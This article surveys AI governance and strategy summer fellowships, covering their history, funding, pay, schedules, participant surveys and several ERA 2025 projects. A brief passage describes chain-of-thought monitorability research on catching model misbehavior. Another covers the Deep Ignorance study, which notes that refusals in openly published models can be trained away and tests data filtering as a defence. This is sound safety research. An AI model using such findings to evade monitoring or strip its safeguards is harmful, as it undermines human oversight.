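# Summer fellowships in AI governance and strategy research

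## What the programs are and who runs them

A summer fellowship in AI governance is a paid research program, eight to twelve weeks long, in which each participant carries out one supervised project on how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. Independent institutes run some programs and university groups run others. Many participants are students or recent graduates, but not all. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, a call for applications from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the US Army among the alumni. Although they are called summer fellowships, several programs now repeat the same format in winter or spring.

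Each fellow has a supervisor (some programs say "mentor"), an experienced researcher who advises on the substance of the project. Most programs also employ research managers, who help fellows plan, stay on schedule and find reviewers, but leave the substance to the supervisor. The title "fellow" can mean different things, even within one organization. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a "Research Fellow" is an experienced member of staff on a two-year contract, while a "Summer Fellow" stays for three months.

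A summer fellow has one project and a fixed end date. GovAI also runs most of the related types of program. Its U.S. AI Policy Program is a twelve-week taught course for people who keep their day jobs, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions each week. Its Research Scholar post lasts a year, and a scholar can move between research, advising policymakers and starting a new organization. In a government placement, the person works inside a public body on what that body needs. GovAI reports that some of its scholars have gone on such secondments.

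Fellows can sometimes stay past the end date. At IAPS, more than half of the last cohort stayed for another four to twelve weeks.

### Two lines of origin

The older line of programs began at Oxford, where Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor of the international politics of AI, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center concerned with humanity's long-run prospects. GovAI traces its origins to two smaller groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. At the end of its first year, it had five full-time researchers and more people asking to join than it could take. It started the fellowship in 2019, accepting five of more than 250 applicants for the summer, and planned a spring and a summer round for the next year.

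In 2021 DeepMind, the AI company, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, and the center left the university. It raised $3.8 million for the following years, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that leaving gave it more freedom in hiring, fundraising and designing programs. The fellowship now runs two rounds a year in London and two in Washington.

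The second line began with students and professors worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It started at Stanford, where two professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught a course on preventing human extinction and were surprised by the interest in it. In May 2020 they launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) with members of the local effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. According to the Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), the first summer program offered undergraduates $7,500 stipends, had money for 10 to 20 projects, and required applicants to find their own mentor and write their own proposal. Most of the proposals concerned climate change, and AI was a minor theme.

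SERI then grew quickly. For 2021 it opened the program to applicants worldwide and ran it online for ten weeks. FHI was not running its own summer fellowship that year, and its staff offered to help with Stanford's, according to SERI's *Summer Research Internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021), so the two organizations' programs were not wholly separate. In 2022 SERI advertised an in-person program in Berkeley covering technical and governance research on AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change (SERI 2022). The 2026 program is back on campus and takes only Stanford students.

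Three other university groups copied the model, and all three have changed their names.

Nandini Shiralkar, an engineering student at Cambridge, set up a summer fellowship under the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in 2021. The 2022 program ran for ten weeks and took students and junior researchers. The fellowship then split off as a separate organization, ERA, originally short for Existential Risk Alliance. It chose a new name partly because it found having BERI, CERI, CHERI, LERI and SERI "just very confusing". In 2024 ERA narrowed its focus to AI, dropping areas such as nuclear security and extreme climate change. ERA says its programs have included more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries.

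The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran an eight-week fellowship in Geneva in 2023. It particularly wanted people interested in governance because it had contacts with policy organizations there (CHERI, 2023). A year later, CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved the program to London. Pivotal Research (2024) called that summer's nine-week round its fourth, and by February 2026 it had reached its seventh. The summer 2026 round also lasted nine weeks, with about 25 fellows and stipends of £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows. Tobias H, who posts Pivotal's announcements on the forum LessWrong, says the next round will run for fifteen weeks from 18 January, which is longer than a usual summer fellowship.

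Chicago's program began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, which ran for twelve weeks and covered AI and biosecurity. By spring 2023 it had become the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, the name it still uses. In 2025 it paid fellows $7,500 with campus housing and meals, or $9,500 without. The 2026 round lasted ten weeks. *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives its subjects as AI safety, nuclear security or the overlap between them. The listing doesn't mention pandemics or climate change, which were both on XLab's list a year earlier.

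So the university line has drifted toward AI, though unevenly. Stanford still invites projects on all four of its original dangers.

### The programs in late 2026

GovAI has opened applications for its summer 2027 fellowships in London and Washington, which run from 7 June to 27 August. GovAI describes the Washington program as bipartisan. It focuses on how American politics shapes AI policy and takes about 20 people a round. Fellows in both cities do independent research. They spend their first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. London also has an Applied Track for projects other than research.

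ERA (2026) is offering ten weeks in Cambridge from 18 January to 26 March 2027, in three tracks: AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. The most detailed public description of the programme, Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), reports that 31 fellows came for eight weeks that year. Each had proposed a project when applying and refined it with a research manager before arriving. Shiralkar said at the time that she wanted fellows to become better researchers and form a community, and that publication was not the main aim.

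IAPS usually has fellows join a supervisor's existing work and accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. All fellows spend the first two weeks in Washington, and for the remaining ten they can stay there, work from London or work remotely.

Stanford's program is the most like an ordinary student research summer, including a poster at the end. The university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) advertises it.

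| Program and round | Length and place | Pay | Fellows | Who chooses the topic | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI London, research track, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, in person | £12,000 | Not stated | Fellow, with supervisor's input | Report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post |
| GovAI Washington, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, in person | $21,000 | About 20 (late 2026) | Fellow, with supervisor's input | Same range as London |
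| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks, Cambridge | Paid | 31 (2023) | Applicant, refined with a research manager (2023) | Publication optional (2023) |
| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks, the first 2 in Washington | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Up to 45 | Usually the supervisor's line of work | Publishable piece on the research track; final presentation |
| CISAC (Stanford), summer 2026 | 10 weeks, on campus | $8,000 | 10 to 20 projects (2020 plan) | Student (2020) | Poster and presentation |

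The pay reflects whom each program hopes to attract. GovAI pays fellows in Washington $1,750 a week, and IAPS pays fellows who work from Washington the same amount, including the supplement. Both programs want people who might have to give up a professional salary to attend. Stanford pays $800 a week to students who are mostly on campus anyway, and its stipend has risen by only $500 since 2020.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) runs a Seasonal Research Fellowship on legal questions. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* puts applications at 9.5 times the 2024 level and announces a first winter round. The report's summary doesn't give the number of applicants, so the growth could be from a small base.

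### Four kinds of question

A policy question is about what a named government, regulator or company should do. For example, ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Shefali Agrawal's governance-track project as *Building AI Security Talent Surge Capacity in the U.S. Government*. The title names the government concerned, and identifiable people in Washington could act on a good answer.

Strategy questions are broader. They concern which goals or courses of action matter most as AI advances, and often no single person or office can adopt the answer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* is an eight-week program for such questions. It invites fellows to explore strategies for reducing suffering in the long-term future, alongside related technical work. A fellow might conclude that one source of future suffering deserves more attention than another, and that conclusion could redirect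 other researchers for years or go unnoticed.

Technical questions are those a researcher answers mainly by building, running or measuring AI systems. One example is chain-of-thought monitorability, which Jacob Davies, a former ERA fellow who is now a research manager there, has worked on. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers run models to test whether a human or another program can catch misbehavior by reading those steps.

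Technical AI governance is technical work that serves policy. For example, Eugene Kim, a lawyer and engineer, built a benchmark at ERA in 2025 for non-compliance with the Fair Housing Act, the American law against housing discrimination (the project appears in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*). Building a benchmark, which is a standardized test for AI systems, is technical work, but the standard in this one comes from a law. Much of the field concerns verification, such as how one country could check where another's AI chips are or what they are being used for. Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford, supervises IAPS fellows on such questions.

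Program tracks do not match these categories neatly. ERA has one track for governance, two with "technical" in the name, and none for strategy, so fellows with a strategy question have to work on it in another track. For example, Chris Leong's project as a technical governance fellow at ERA was *The Case for Wise AI Advisors*, which, judging by its title, argues about which direction AI development should take.

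### Who pays, and who reports

One funder stands behind both lines of origin. Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker whose grants Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)* now files under its new name, Coefficient Giving. It had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and SERI more than $1.5 million by June of that year, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Those totals cover the organizations as a whole. Other grants were for the fellowships in particular:

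- $210,000 for SERI's summer stipends
- $286,500 for the Swiss program that became Pivotal
- $301,800 for XLab in 2024
- $380,800 for XLab in 2025, a pair of grants recorded in Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*

Open Philanthropy also paid for ERA's 2023 round.

The other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn gives, had contributed over $600,000 to GovAI and $125,000 to SERI by mid-2022, and Effective Altruism Funds had given less to each. One of GovAI's donors in 2021 asked to remain anonymous, and GovAI said only that the donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

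Open Philanthropy described the Swiss grants as part of "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risk, and the 2025 Chicago grants as building capacity to deal with risks from AI. In both cases, it was funding the development of people to work on these risks. A funder with that aim has reason to ask how many fellows stayed in the field, but much less reason to pay someone to find out whether a regulator used their reports. This probably explains much about the kind of evidence that exists.

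Most of that evidence comes from the programs, which hold the lists of applicants and alumni and decide which projects to feature in annual reports and in round-ups such as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024). The outside sources are not fully independent. Staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received the $210,000 for SERI's stipends, reviewed Open Philanthropy's description of the grant before publication. Trinity College's article about ERA is a favorable profile of one of the college's own students and quotes her fellows and a member of her staff. This matters more for claims about influence than for dates, stipends and cohort sizes, which are easy to check and which the programs have little to gain by misstating.

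According to GovAI's list of openings, past Research Scholars, who had a year to work rather than a summer, have helped "inform frontier AI company safety frameworks". A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when a model has them. Shaping one would be a real achievement, but "inform" could cover anything from a phone call to a paragraph that the company adopted.

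Uptake is any later use of a report by a government, a company or other researchers. Evidence that a report had influence falls into four levels. The weakest is that someone cites the report or consults its author. Stronger evidence is that a specific element of the report reappears in the decision, and it is stronger still if an independent participant says that the report mattered. The strongest evidence is a reason to think the decision would have been different without the report or without the fellowship. GovAI's sentence names no company or document, so on its own it does not reach even the first level.

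## How a policy project runs over eight to twelve weeks

A fellow with a policy question narrows it, gets a supervisor, reads, interviews people, writes a draft, sends it out for comment and presents the result. The steps overlap, and some fellows change the question halfway through. As a hypothetical example, a fellow might want to work on AI incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

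### Choosing and narrowing the question

Most projects start from a proposal. In a guide for applicants, SERI asked for fewer than 500 words containing a research question, a method, an argument that the answer would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. SERI considered one sample question, "What government policies would best reduce risks of pandemics?", impossible to answer in ten weeks. It approved of a plan to build deliberately simplified mathematical models of bargaining in a crisis, to look for ways of preventing rapid escalation.

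Fellows don't always work on the project they proposed. In 2020 FHI ran a six-week remote fellowship for 27 people, 13 of them working on AI governance. According to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, the organizers used proposals to judge applicants and then let them work on something else. GovAI's fellows also settle on a topic after they arrive. They now have two weeks to explore, while GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* allowed "the first week or two". ERA develops ideas with fellows earlier, between acceptance and arrival, according to its *About the Fellowship*.

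The usual mistake is choosing too broad a question. *Frank Feedback Given To Very Junior Researchers* describes many drafts in which the question has many cruxes (factors that could completely change the conclusion) and the writer has found only a few of them. A second mistake is writing without a reader in mind. Akash, who supervised ERA fellows in 2024, warns in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* that people can spend months on a 20-to-50-page paper and then find that nobody in a position to act has any use for it.

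In an invented example, a fellow narrows "How should governments deal with AI incidents?" to "Which near misses should British AI developers have to report, to whom, and within how many days?" Unlike the original question, the narrower one has a likely reader in the British government and an answer that would fit in a memo. Strategy questions are harder to narrow this way.

Akash allows exceptions for fellows who do a project mainly to gain expertise, or who write for officials who aren't interested yet but will have only a few weeks to decide once they are. Even these fellows should finish this stage with something in writing. Akash writes a one- or two-page outline of the motivation and current thinking, and sends it to about ten people.

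Leaving the question open can also be hard on the fellow. Fifteen of FHI's 27 fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health during the summer of 2020. Four said the fellowship had contributed, and two of those four blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success. The pandemic makes the figure of fifteen hard to interpret, but the complaint about unclear success would apply in any year.

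### Finding a supervisor

At ERA, the research manager matches each fellow with an outside expert based on the fellow's proposal, background and career goals. Fellows can suggest names, but ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't guarantee a particular expert. The fellow and expert have an hour-long call each week. The expert comments on the research, suggests sources and can introduce the fellow to other people in the field.

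FHI's organizers had less trouble finding supervisors than they had expected. They found 18 for 24 fellows, while the other three fellows had none, and knew of at least ten more people who would probably have agreed if a fellow had been working on the right topic. Matching fellows with supervisors who knew their subject was harder. Eight fellows said a different supervisor could have helped more by knowing more about the subject, though nearly all of them gave their own supervisor top marks. Four others said a different supervisor could have helped more by providing more structure and accountability.

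In programs that have research managers, providing structure is largely their job. In 2023 ERA's research managers met each fellow for an hour a week and spent about half an hour preparing. Before the program began, they spent one to three hours with each fellow working out how the project was supposed to lead to change in the world. ERA found this useful when a project changed direction, because the fellow and manager could see which assumption had failed and restart from there.

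### Reading and interviews

Once the fellow has a question, they need to find out what others have written about it. Some proposals fail at this point. SERI gives the example of an applicant who asks which government institutions would better represent future generations, a question that several papers have already answered. After this reading, the fellow should have a gap to fill and a list of people to talk to.

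Background reading can go on too long. A leader of the 2022 Cambridge program, who advised fellows there and at Stanford, found that most junior researchers start writing too late. They read widely, and much of what they read has little to do with the question. Writing a rough draft early shows them which background they lack.

Interviews can supply what the documents leave out. In the invented project, an official could say how many incident reports a small team can read in a month, and a company lawyer could say which details the company would resist putting in writing. The fellow needs the short outline for these conversations and a clear request, such as for an opinion on one argument or on whether the project is worth doing.

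Fellows often wait too long to talk to other people about their projects. Akash says a classic failure is working for several months before hearing of a consideration that would have reshaped the project near the start. Akash thinks junior researchers are too shy about contacting senior people and suggests beginning with less intimidating ones. A commenter on Akash's post thought it would not be crazy to spend half the project talking to people.

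### Drafting and outside review

When drafting, the fellow turns the notes into a document with a conclusion. It need not be a long paper. ERA accepts policy briefs, working papers, technical reports and other formats, and Akash recommends considering memos, draft legislation and short explainers. The fellow studying incidents might do best with two pages of proposed rules and a longer explanation attached.

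The 2022 Cambridge leader kept finding the same faults in drafts. Some fellows never stated an overall view, although by that point they knew more about their topic than almost anyone who would read the paper. Others let the scope grow as they wrote, or missed objections that a reader would see immediately. To catch those objections, the leader suggested setting a timer for five minutes and listing counterarguments without trying to answer them.

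The draft then goes to people outside the project for comment, and the research manager often helps to find them. Fellows at GovAI also comment on each other's work in work-in-progress meetings, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. The main difficulty is timing, because a fellow has little time to fix a serious flaw that a reviewer finds in the last week. In 2023, ERA's research managers spent one to two hours per fellow on feedback after the program had ended, so some of the review fell outside the paid weeks.

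### The final presentation

Most fellows finish with a talk. At FHI, 23 of the 27 fellows took part, and each presenter had ten minutes plus five for questions. *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* dates the 2022 Cambridge symposium to 5 September, four days before that program ended. ERA now expects both a symposium talk and a written output.

FHI asked fellows to rate each part of its program on a scale where 0 meant neutral, 1 valuable and 2 very valuable. Final presentations averaged 1.00, compared with 1.73 for supervision and 1.67 for one-to-one introductions to researchers. The organizers doubted that the presentations were worth repeating in that form, given the time they took.

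A talk forces the fellow to reach a conclusion by a fixed date, but the audience may be mostly other fellows and staff. ERA noted in 2023 that few outsiders had come to its symposium. Officials who could use the report are unlikely to attend, so someone has to send it to them. Akash warns fellows not to expect policymakers to come across their work by chance.

### How many hours are left for research

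Ten weeks of 40 hours come to 400 hours. The table below subtracts the scheduled activities and makes the same calculation for eight and twelve weeks. All the deductions are assumptions, since the programs don't publish timesheets:

- Orientation takes two days, the length of ERA's introductory workshop in 2023.
- Seminars and workshops take three hours a week. ERA put on more than 30 speakers and more than 15 workshops in eight weeks in 2025, so this is about half of them if each lasts an hour.
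- Career events and networking take two hours a week, which is a guess.
- The final presentation takes three days, two to prepare and one to attend the symposium.

| Hours | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 320 | 400 | 480 |
| Orientation | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Seminars and workshops | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Career events and networking | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Final presentation | 24 | 24 | 24 |
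| **Left for research and review** | **240** | **310** | **380** |

A twelve-week program is 50% longer than an eight-week one but leaves 58% more time for research, because orientation and the presentation take the same amount of time in both.

In a ten-week program, an hour a week with the supervisor and another with the research manager take 20 of the 310 hours. If the fellow spends the first two weeks exploring topics, as at GovAI, that uses another 50 hours, which is all the time left in those weeks after orientation, events and meetings. That leaves 240 hours, or six full-time weeks. One plausible division is 70 hours for reading, 40 for ten interviews (four hours each, including preparation and notes), 80 for drafting and 50 for review and revision.

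On this schedule, the fellow has about 33 free hours a week from week three and finishes the draft toward the end of week eight. If reviewers take two weeks, their comments arrive in the last days of the program. The budget includes 50 hours for review, but most of them fall before there is anything to revise. A fellow can get comments earlier by sending out sections as they are ready or by cutting the reading. Programs that give fellows a topic from the supervisor's existing work, as IAPS usually does, can save much of the 50 hours spent exploring.

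Fellows tend to ask for more time however long the program is. In 2018, fellows told the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the predecessor of FHI's program, that six weeks was too short. It moved to eight weeks in 2019, and fellows again said that was too short. In 2020, when the program was six weeks again, FHI asked fellows how much of the value came from each week. The averages were between 14% and 17%, with no decline toward the end. FHI's organizers agreed that six weeks was a little short for a research project, but they were unsure about extending it because they expected most of the benefit to come from contacts, skills and changed career plans rather than finished reports.

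### The 2022 joint survey

In the summer of 2022, the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge programs (SERI, CHERI and CERI) asked their fellows the same questions at the beginning, middle and end of their fellowships. These surveys are the most detailed public comparison of how such projects go, though they cover all of the programs' subjects, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI policy.

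The programs listed 78 participants: 33 at Stanford, 21 in the Swiss program and 24 at Cambridge. Of these, 68 answered at least one survey, 50 answered the last and only 20 answered all three. Fellows identified themselves by an anonymous code so the analyst could follow each person through the summer. Of the 50 who answered the last survey, the analyst could match 25 to a first survey and 29 to a middle one. Two pairs of fellows had matching codes, so the analyst lost another four sets of answers.

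Fellows divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their supervisor and anyone else. Almost every Stanford fellow claimed less than half the credit, while most Cambridge fellows claimed more than half. Stanford didn't ask applicants for a project proposal that year, which probably explains part of the difference. A minority of fellows got their idea mainly from a third party.

Nearly all fellows found their supervisor pleasant to deal with, but their ratings of the supervisor's usefulness fell into two clusters, one high and one lower. Some supervisors may have helped a lot while others didn't. The wording of the scale could also explain the split, because the lowest rating was labelled "not very useful", which some fellows may have read as milder than others did.

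At the start and end of the programs, fellows rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be taking on a research project of at least a year. The average barely changed, with many ratings rising slightly and a few falling sharply. As a rough control, fellows also rated their comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as founding an organization. Comfort with those rose more than comfort with research in all three programs, although the programs were meant to teach research.

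Fellows rated the improvement in their research skills at 5.7 on average, where 5 meant what they would expect from an academic internship of similar length.

**Teamwork.** Few fellows worked in teams, but many thought teamwork would have improved their output and enjoyment. No one who worked in a team thought they would have been more productive alone. This is weak evidence for assigning people to teams, since those who worked in teams may have wanted to from the start.

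By the end, fully remote fellows would have felt comfortable asking about four other participants for a career favor, compared with about ten for fellows who attended in person for all or part of the summer. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two people, and the others with five. Fellows who attended in person for only part of the summer got most of the benefit of full attendance. However, the remote group came mostly from Stanford, because Cambridge was almost entirely in person and the Swiss program almost entirely mixed, so some of the gap could be due to Stanford's program.

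In the survey, fellows most often said that without the program they would have done an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, or another job in effective altruism. Most fellows enjoyed the summer, with average ratings of 8 to 9 out of 10. A few lost a lot of time to organizational problems. One Cambridge fellow estimated losing 200 hours, half of a ten-week program, though the question was loosely worded and the fellow still rated the program 7 out of 10.

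The completion rate would be the most useful result for judging project length. In the first survey, fellows estimated how likely they were to finish their project during the program, and in the last they reported whether they had. The published results compare these answers only in a chart, with no figures in the text for how many projects fellows finished or how far they had overestimated themselves.

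Fellows may have learned a lot even though their comfort scores stayed flat. A fellow who discovers how hard research is may become both more skilled and less confident, and one who starts at 9 has little room to rise. The 5.7 for skill may overstate the gain, because it comes from people judging whether they benefited from a summer they had just given up. They were also asked to compare the fellowship with an internship, which many may never have done. No supervisor or outside reader rated the fellows' work before and after, which would have helped separate these explanations.

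The favorable results are less certain because 28 of the 78 participants never answered the last survey, and people who had lost interest or fallen behind were probably less likely to fill it in. If those 28 would have rated their skill gain at 4 on average, the overall figure would fall from 5.7 to about 5.1, roughly the same as for an academic internship. The data on changes over the summer cover only 25 matched fellows across three programs, or about eight per program, so one person's bad summer can noticeably move a program's average. The analyst had also helped design Cambridge's application process, but had not helped run its fellowship.

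### What ERA learned in 2023

For the summer of 2023, the Cambridge program, by then called ERA, accepted 31 people from 631 applications. This was more than it had planned, because the applications were so good. *Hiring Retrospective* (2023), which ERA published after that summer, lists mistakes it thought it had made in choosing them. It had been unclear about how much experience it wanted, and each assessor had marked whole applications. ERA then thought one person should mark the same question for everyone, to make the scores easier to compare.

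ERA held 34 speaker events in eight weeks. In its final survey, fellows gave an average of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they had gained and 7.1 for research skills. Fellows with broad projects benefited more from the events than those with narrow ones, and many fellows wanted training in the methods their projects needed. ERA admitted that it had tried to teach methods and mostly failed. This is hard partly because a fellow studying treaties needs different methods from one working on the mathematics of AI agents. Fellows also complained that events were announced at the last minute, and one gave the events 9 for quality but 2 for organization.

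Most fellows got more from discussing the substance of their project with their supervisor than with their research manager. They valued the managers for quick feedback, encouragement and introductions, and for being around the office. Some thought the managers were too junior, and some wanted joint meetings with their manager and supervisor. One felt their manager wasn't invested in the project.

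Planning was a common weakness. Fellows wanted help setting realistic goals and a clearer idea, before they arrived, of what to finish by when. ERA's managers found that agreeing on goals for the following week helped some fellows avoid underestimating their tasks. They say fellows tend to assume, for example, that a section will take only a day to write, or that the software they need already exists when it doesn't. Some fellows would have liked more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with.

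Most of ERA's fellows responded, though ERA acknowledged that the more critical ones may have been less likely to reply. During the program, ERA rated the risk of few research outputs as moderate. In its accounts of events and research management, it reported how satisfied fellows were but not how many finished their projects. The closest figure to a completion rate in these reviews comes from FHI, where 23 of 27 fellows presented their work in 2020, though a fellow can give a ten-minute talk about an unfinished report.

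ERA's program is now two weeks longer, and the winter 2027 round pays £10,000. ERA may also extend a few fellowships so fellows can continue their research, sometimes with more money.

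## How strategy questions fare against technical ones

Fellows get about the same number of research hours whatever their question, but those hours are much more productive on some questions than on others. A fellow testing a change to an AI model can find out within days that the idea doesn't work, while a fellow asking which goals matter most as AI advances may not find out for years that an answer is wrong. Policy questions fall in between, and the narrow ones are much closer to experiments than to strategy.

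### Six differences

The most important difference is how soon a fellow learns that an idea is wrong. On a technical question, the fellow can run an experiment and see whether the score supports the idea. On a narrow policy question, the fellow can often find out by reading a law or from one conversation with an official, who may point out that the proposed rule already exists. But a fellow who concludes that democracies should try to stay well ahead of other countries in AI has mostly other people's opinions to go on, because the events that would prove this wrong haven't happened yet.

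Outside readers have the same trouble checking the result. A programmer who doubts an experiment can rerun it. Someone who doubts a policy report can at least compare it with the law it discusses, though judging the recommendation may take an expert. To judge a strategy argument, a reader has to notice which considerations are missing, and that usually takes someone who has thought about the subject longer than the fellow has.

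Technical questions often require programming and statistics, which take years to learn, but a fellowship can test applicants for these skills. A fellow with a narrow policy question needs to know one law or institution well. Strategy questions often draw on economics, international relations and computer science at once, and it's harder to tell from an interview whether an applicant knows enough.

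Some strategy questions also depend on private information. Anyone can study an AI model that its developer has published, but people outside a government see only part of what its officials think. Kateryna Halstead's summer 2025 project at ERA, for example, was about how American and Chinese officials' perceptions of AI's future influence their policymaking.

Fellows have more trouble telling when a strategy project is finished. An experiment is over when the fellow has done the planned runs, even if the result is negative. A policy fellow can stop once they have a proposal that its intended reader could adopt. A strategy fellow can always add another consideration, and it could reverse the conclusion.

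Answers to strategy questions tend to go out of date more slowly than answers to technical ones. A good argument about long-run goals can survive many changes in the law, although a policy recommendation can become obsolete as soon as a legislature acts. Experimental results stay true of the models the fellow tested, but newer models may behave differently.

| | Technical question | Narrow policy question | Strategy question |
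|---|---|---|---|
| When a fellow learns the idea is wrong | Days or weeks | Days or weeks, from a text or an official | Often not during the program |
| Whether a non-expert can check the result | Partly; any competent programmer can rerun it | The facts, yes; the recommendation, less so | Rarely |
| Background | Deep skill in one area | One law or institution | Several fields |
| Private information | Little, for published models | Some | Often a lot |
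| What counts as finished | The planned experiments | A proposal the reader could adopt | No natural end |
| How fast the answer goes stale | With new models | With the next law or guideline | Slowly, unless a premise fails |

These are rough judgments, and individual projects differ. For example, a technical fellow who needs a company's unpublished model has as much trouble getting private information as anyone.

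### Four projects from ERA's summer 2025 cohort

ERA's summer 2025 program ran for eight weeks, from 29 June to 24 August. It had 30 fellows, with 12 in governance, nine in technical governance and nine in technical safety. ERA chose them by late April, so some planning happened before the program began.

The best-known paper connected with this cohort, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), is about keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI models. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant facts. If they then publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, other people can train the refusals away. The paper tested whether removing the dangerous material before training works better.

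Their filter searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of research related to biological weapons. It removed documents with two or more of these terms, though for part of the training text a second program reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and gave them a multiple-choice test on biology related to such weapons. The models trained on filtered text scored close to random guessing and lost little general knowledge. When the team tried to undo the filtering by training these models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific papers, their scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

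The project shows how quickly experiments can expose a bad idea. The team also trained models on synthetic documents and reported that this didn't work well. It found that filtering didn't stop a model from using information from a relevant passage in its prompt. Models can sometimes guess the right option on the test without knowing the subject, so Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, made versions that were harder to guess.

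Other researchers could check the main result too. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic soon reported similar findings using a different method, and that both are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. Even a clean technical result can leave a strategy question open. A reader of O'Brien's post pointed out that a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its scientific knowledge, and none of these experiments settles whether it could.

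However, *Deep Ignorance* is a poor example of what a fellow can do in eight weeks, because the project was well advanced before the program began. The idea came from Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, and Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that the question had long intrigued her. O'Brien's profile on ERA's website, apparently written around the start of the program, says he had recently finished a contract with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It lists a different project for the summer, *Deep Forgetting*, on making models unlearn material during training. *Deep Ignorance* was out by 12 August, in the program's seventh week, when the University of Oxford announced it in *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous*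 (2025), which credits the research to Oxford, EleutherAI and the institute.

ERA's contribution came late in the project. It paid part of O'Brien's costs, and the paper thanks five other members of the cohort for helpful discussions. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* quotes a 2025 fellow, almost certainly O'Brien, the only member of the cohort among the paper's authors, as saying that ERA had "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy". The fellow's explanation covers only dissemination, saying that advice from the research manager, speakers and other fellows persuaded them to focus on getting the work in front of people at leading AI companies. This is one fellow's judgment, on a page where ERA presents its successes, but the fellow knew the project well and claims little about ERA's effect on the research itself.

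The governance project with the clearest reader was Jake Charnock's. ERA lists it as *Mandating scalable structured access for frontier models*. In July 2025, during the program, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that helps AI companies show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. The code expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most advanced models, without explaining in practical terms what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels:

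- At the first level, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, and the company tells them little else.
- At the second, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about how the company trained and tested it.
- At the third, they have full access to its internal workings and get comprehensive information.

Someone with no background in the subject can check parts of this. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. Deciding whether the three levels match the code's three standards ("best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative") takes more judgment. Charnock and colleagues say only that they believe the levels match, and that the standards may change. Still, officials in Brussels could tell them if they had misread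 the code, whereas no one can check most strategy arguments that way.

The paper came out on 21 January 2026, five months after the program. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so the team was still adding evidence at least a month after Charnock's fellowship ended. By publication, his co-authors included O'Brien and Stephen Casper, the two lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*, and a researcher at GovAI. The team had also sensibly narrowed the question. The title changed from "mandating" access to "expanding" it, and the finished paper mostly offers a way to describe access, with less emphasis on who should require it.

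James Zhang's project in the technical governance track was on emergency response measures for AI risks. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) recommend that China require leading AI developers to have safety frameworks. China's emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks would fit the prevention and monitoring phases, because developers would plan their tests and responses in advance. Although it came from a technical track, the paper analyzes documents and doesn't report any experiments.

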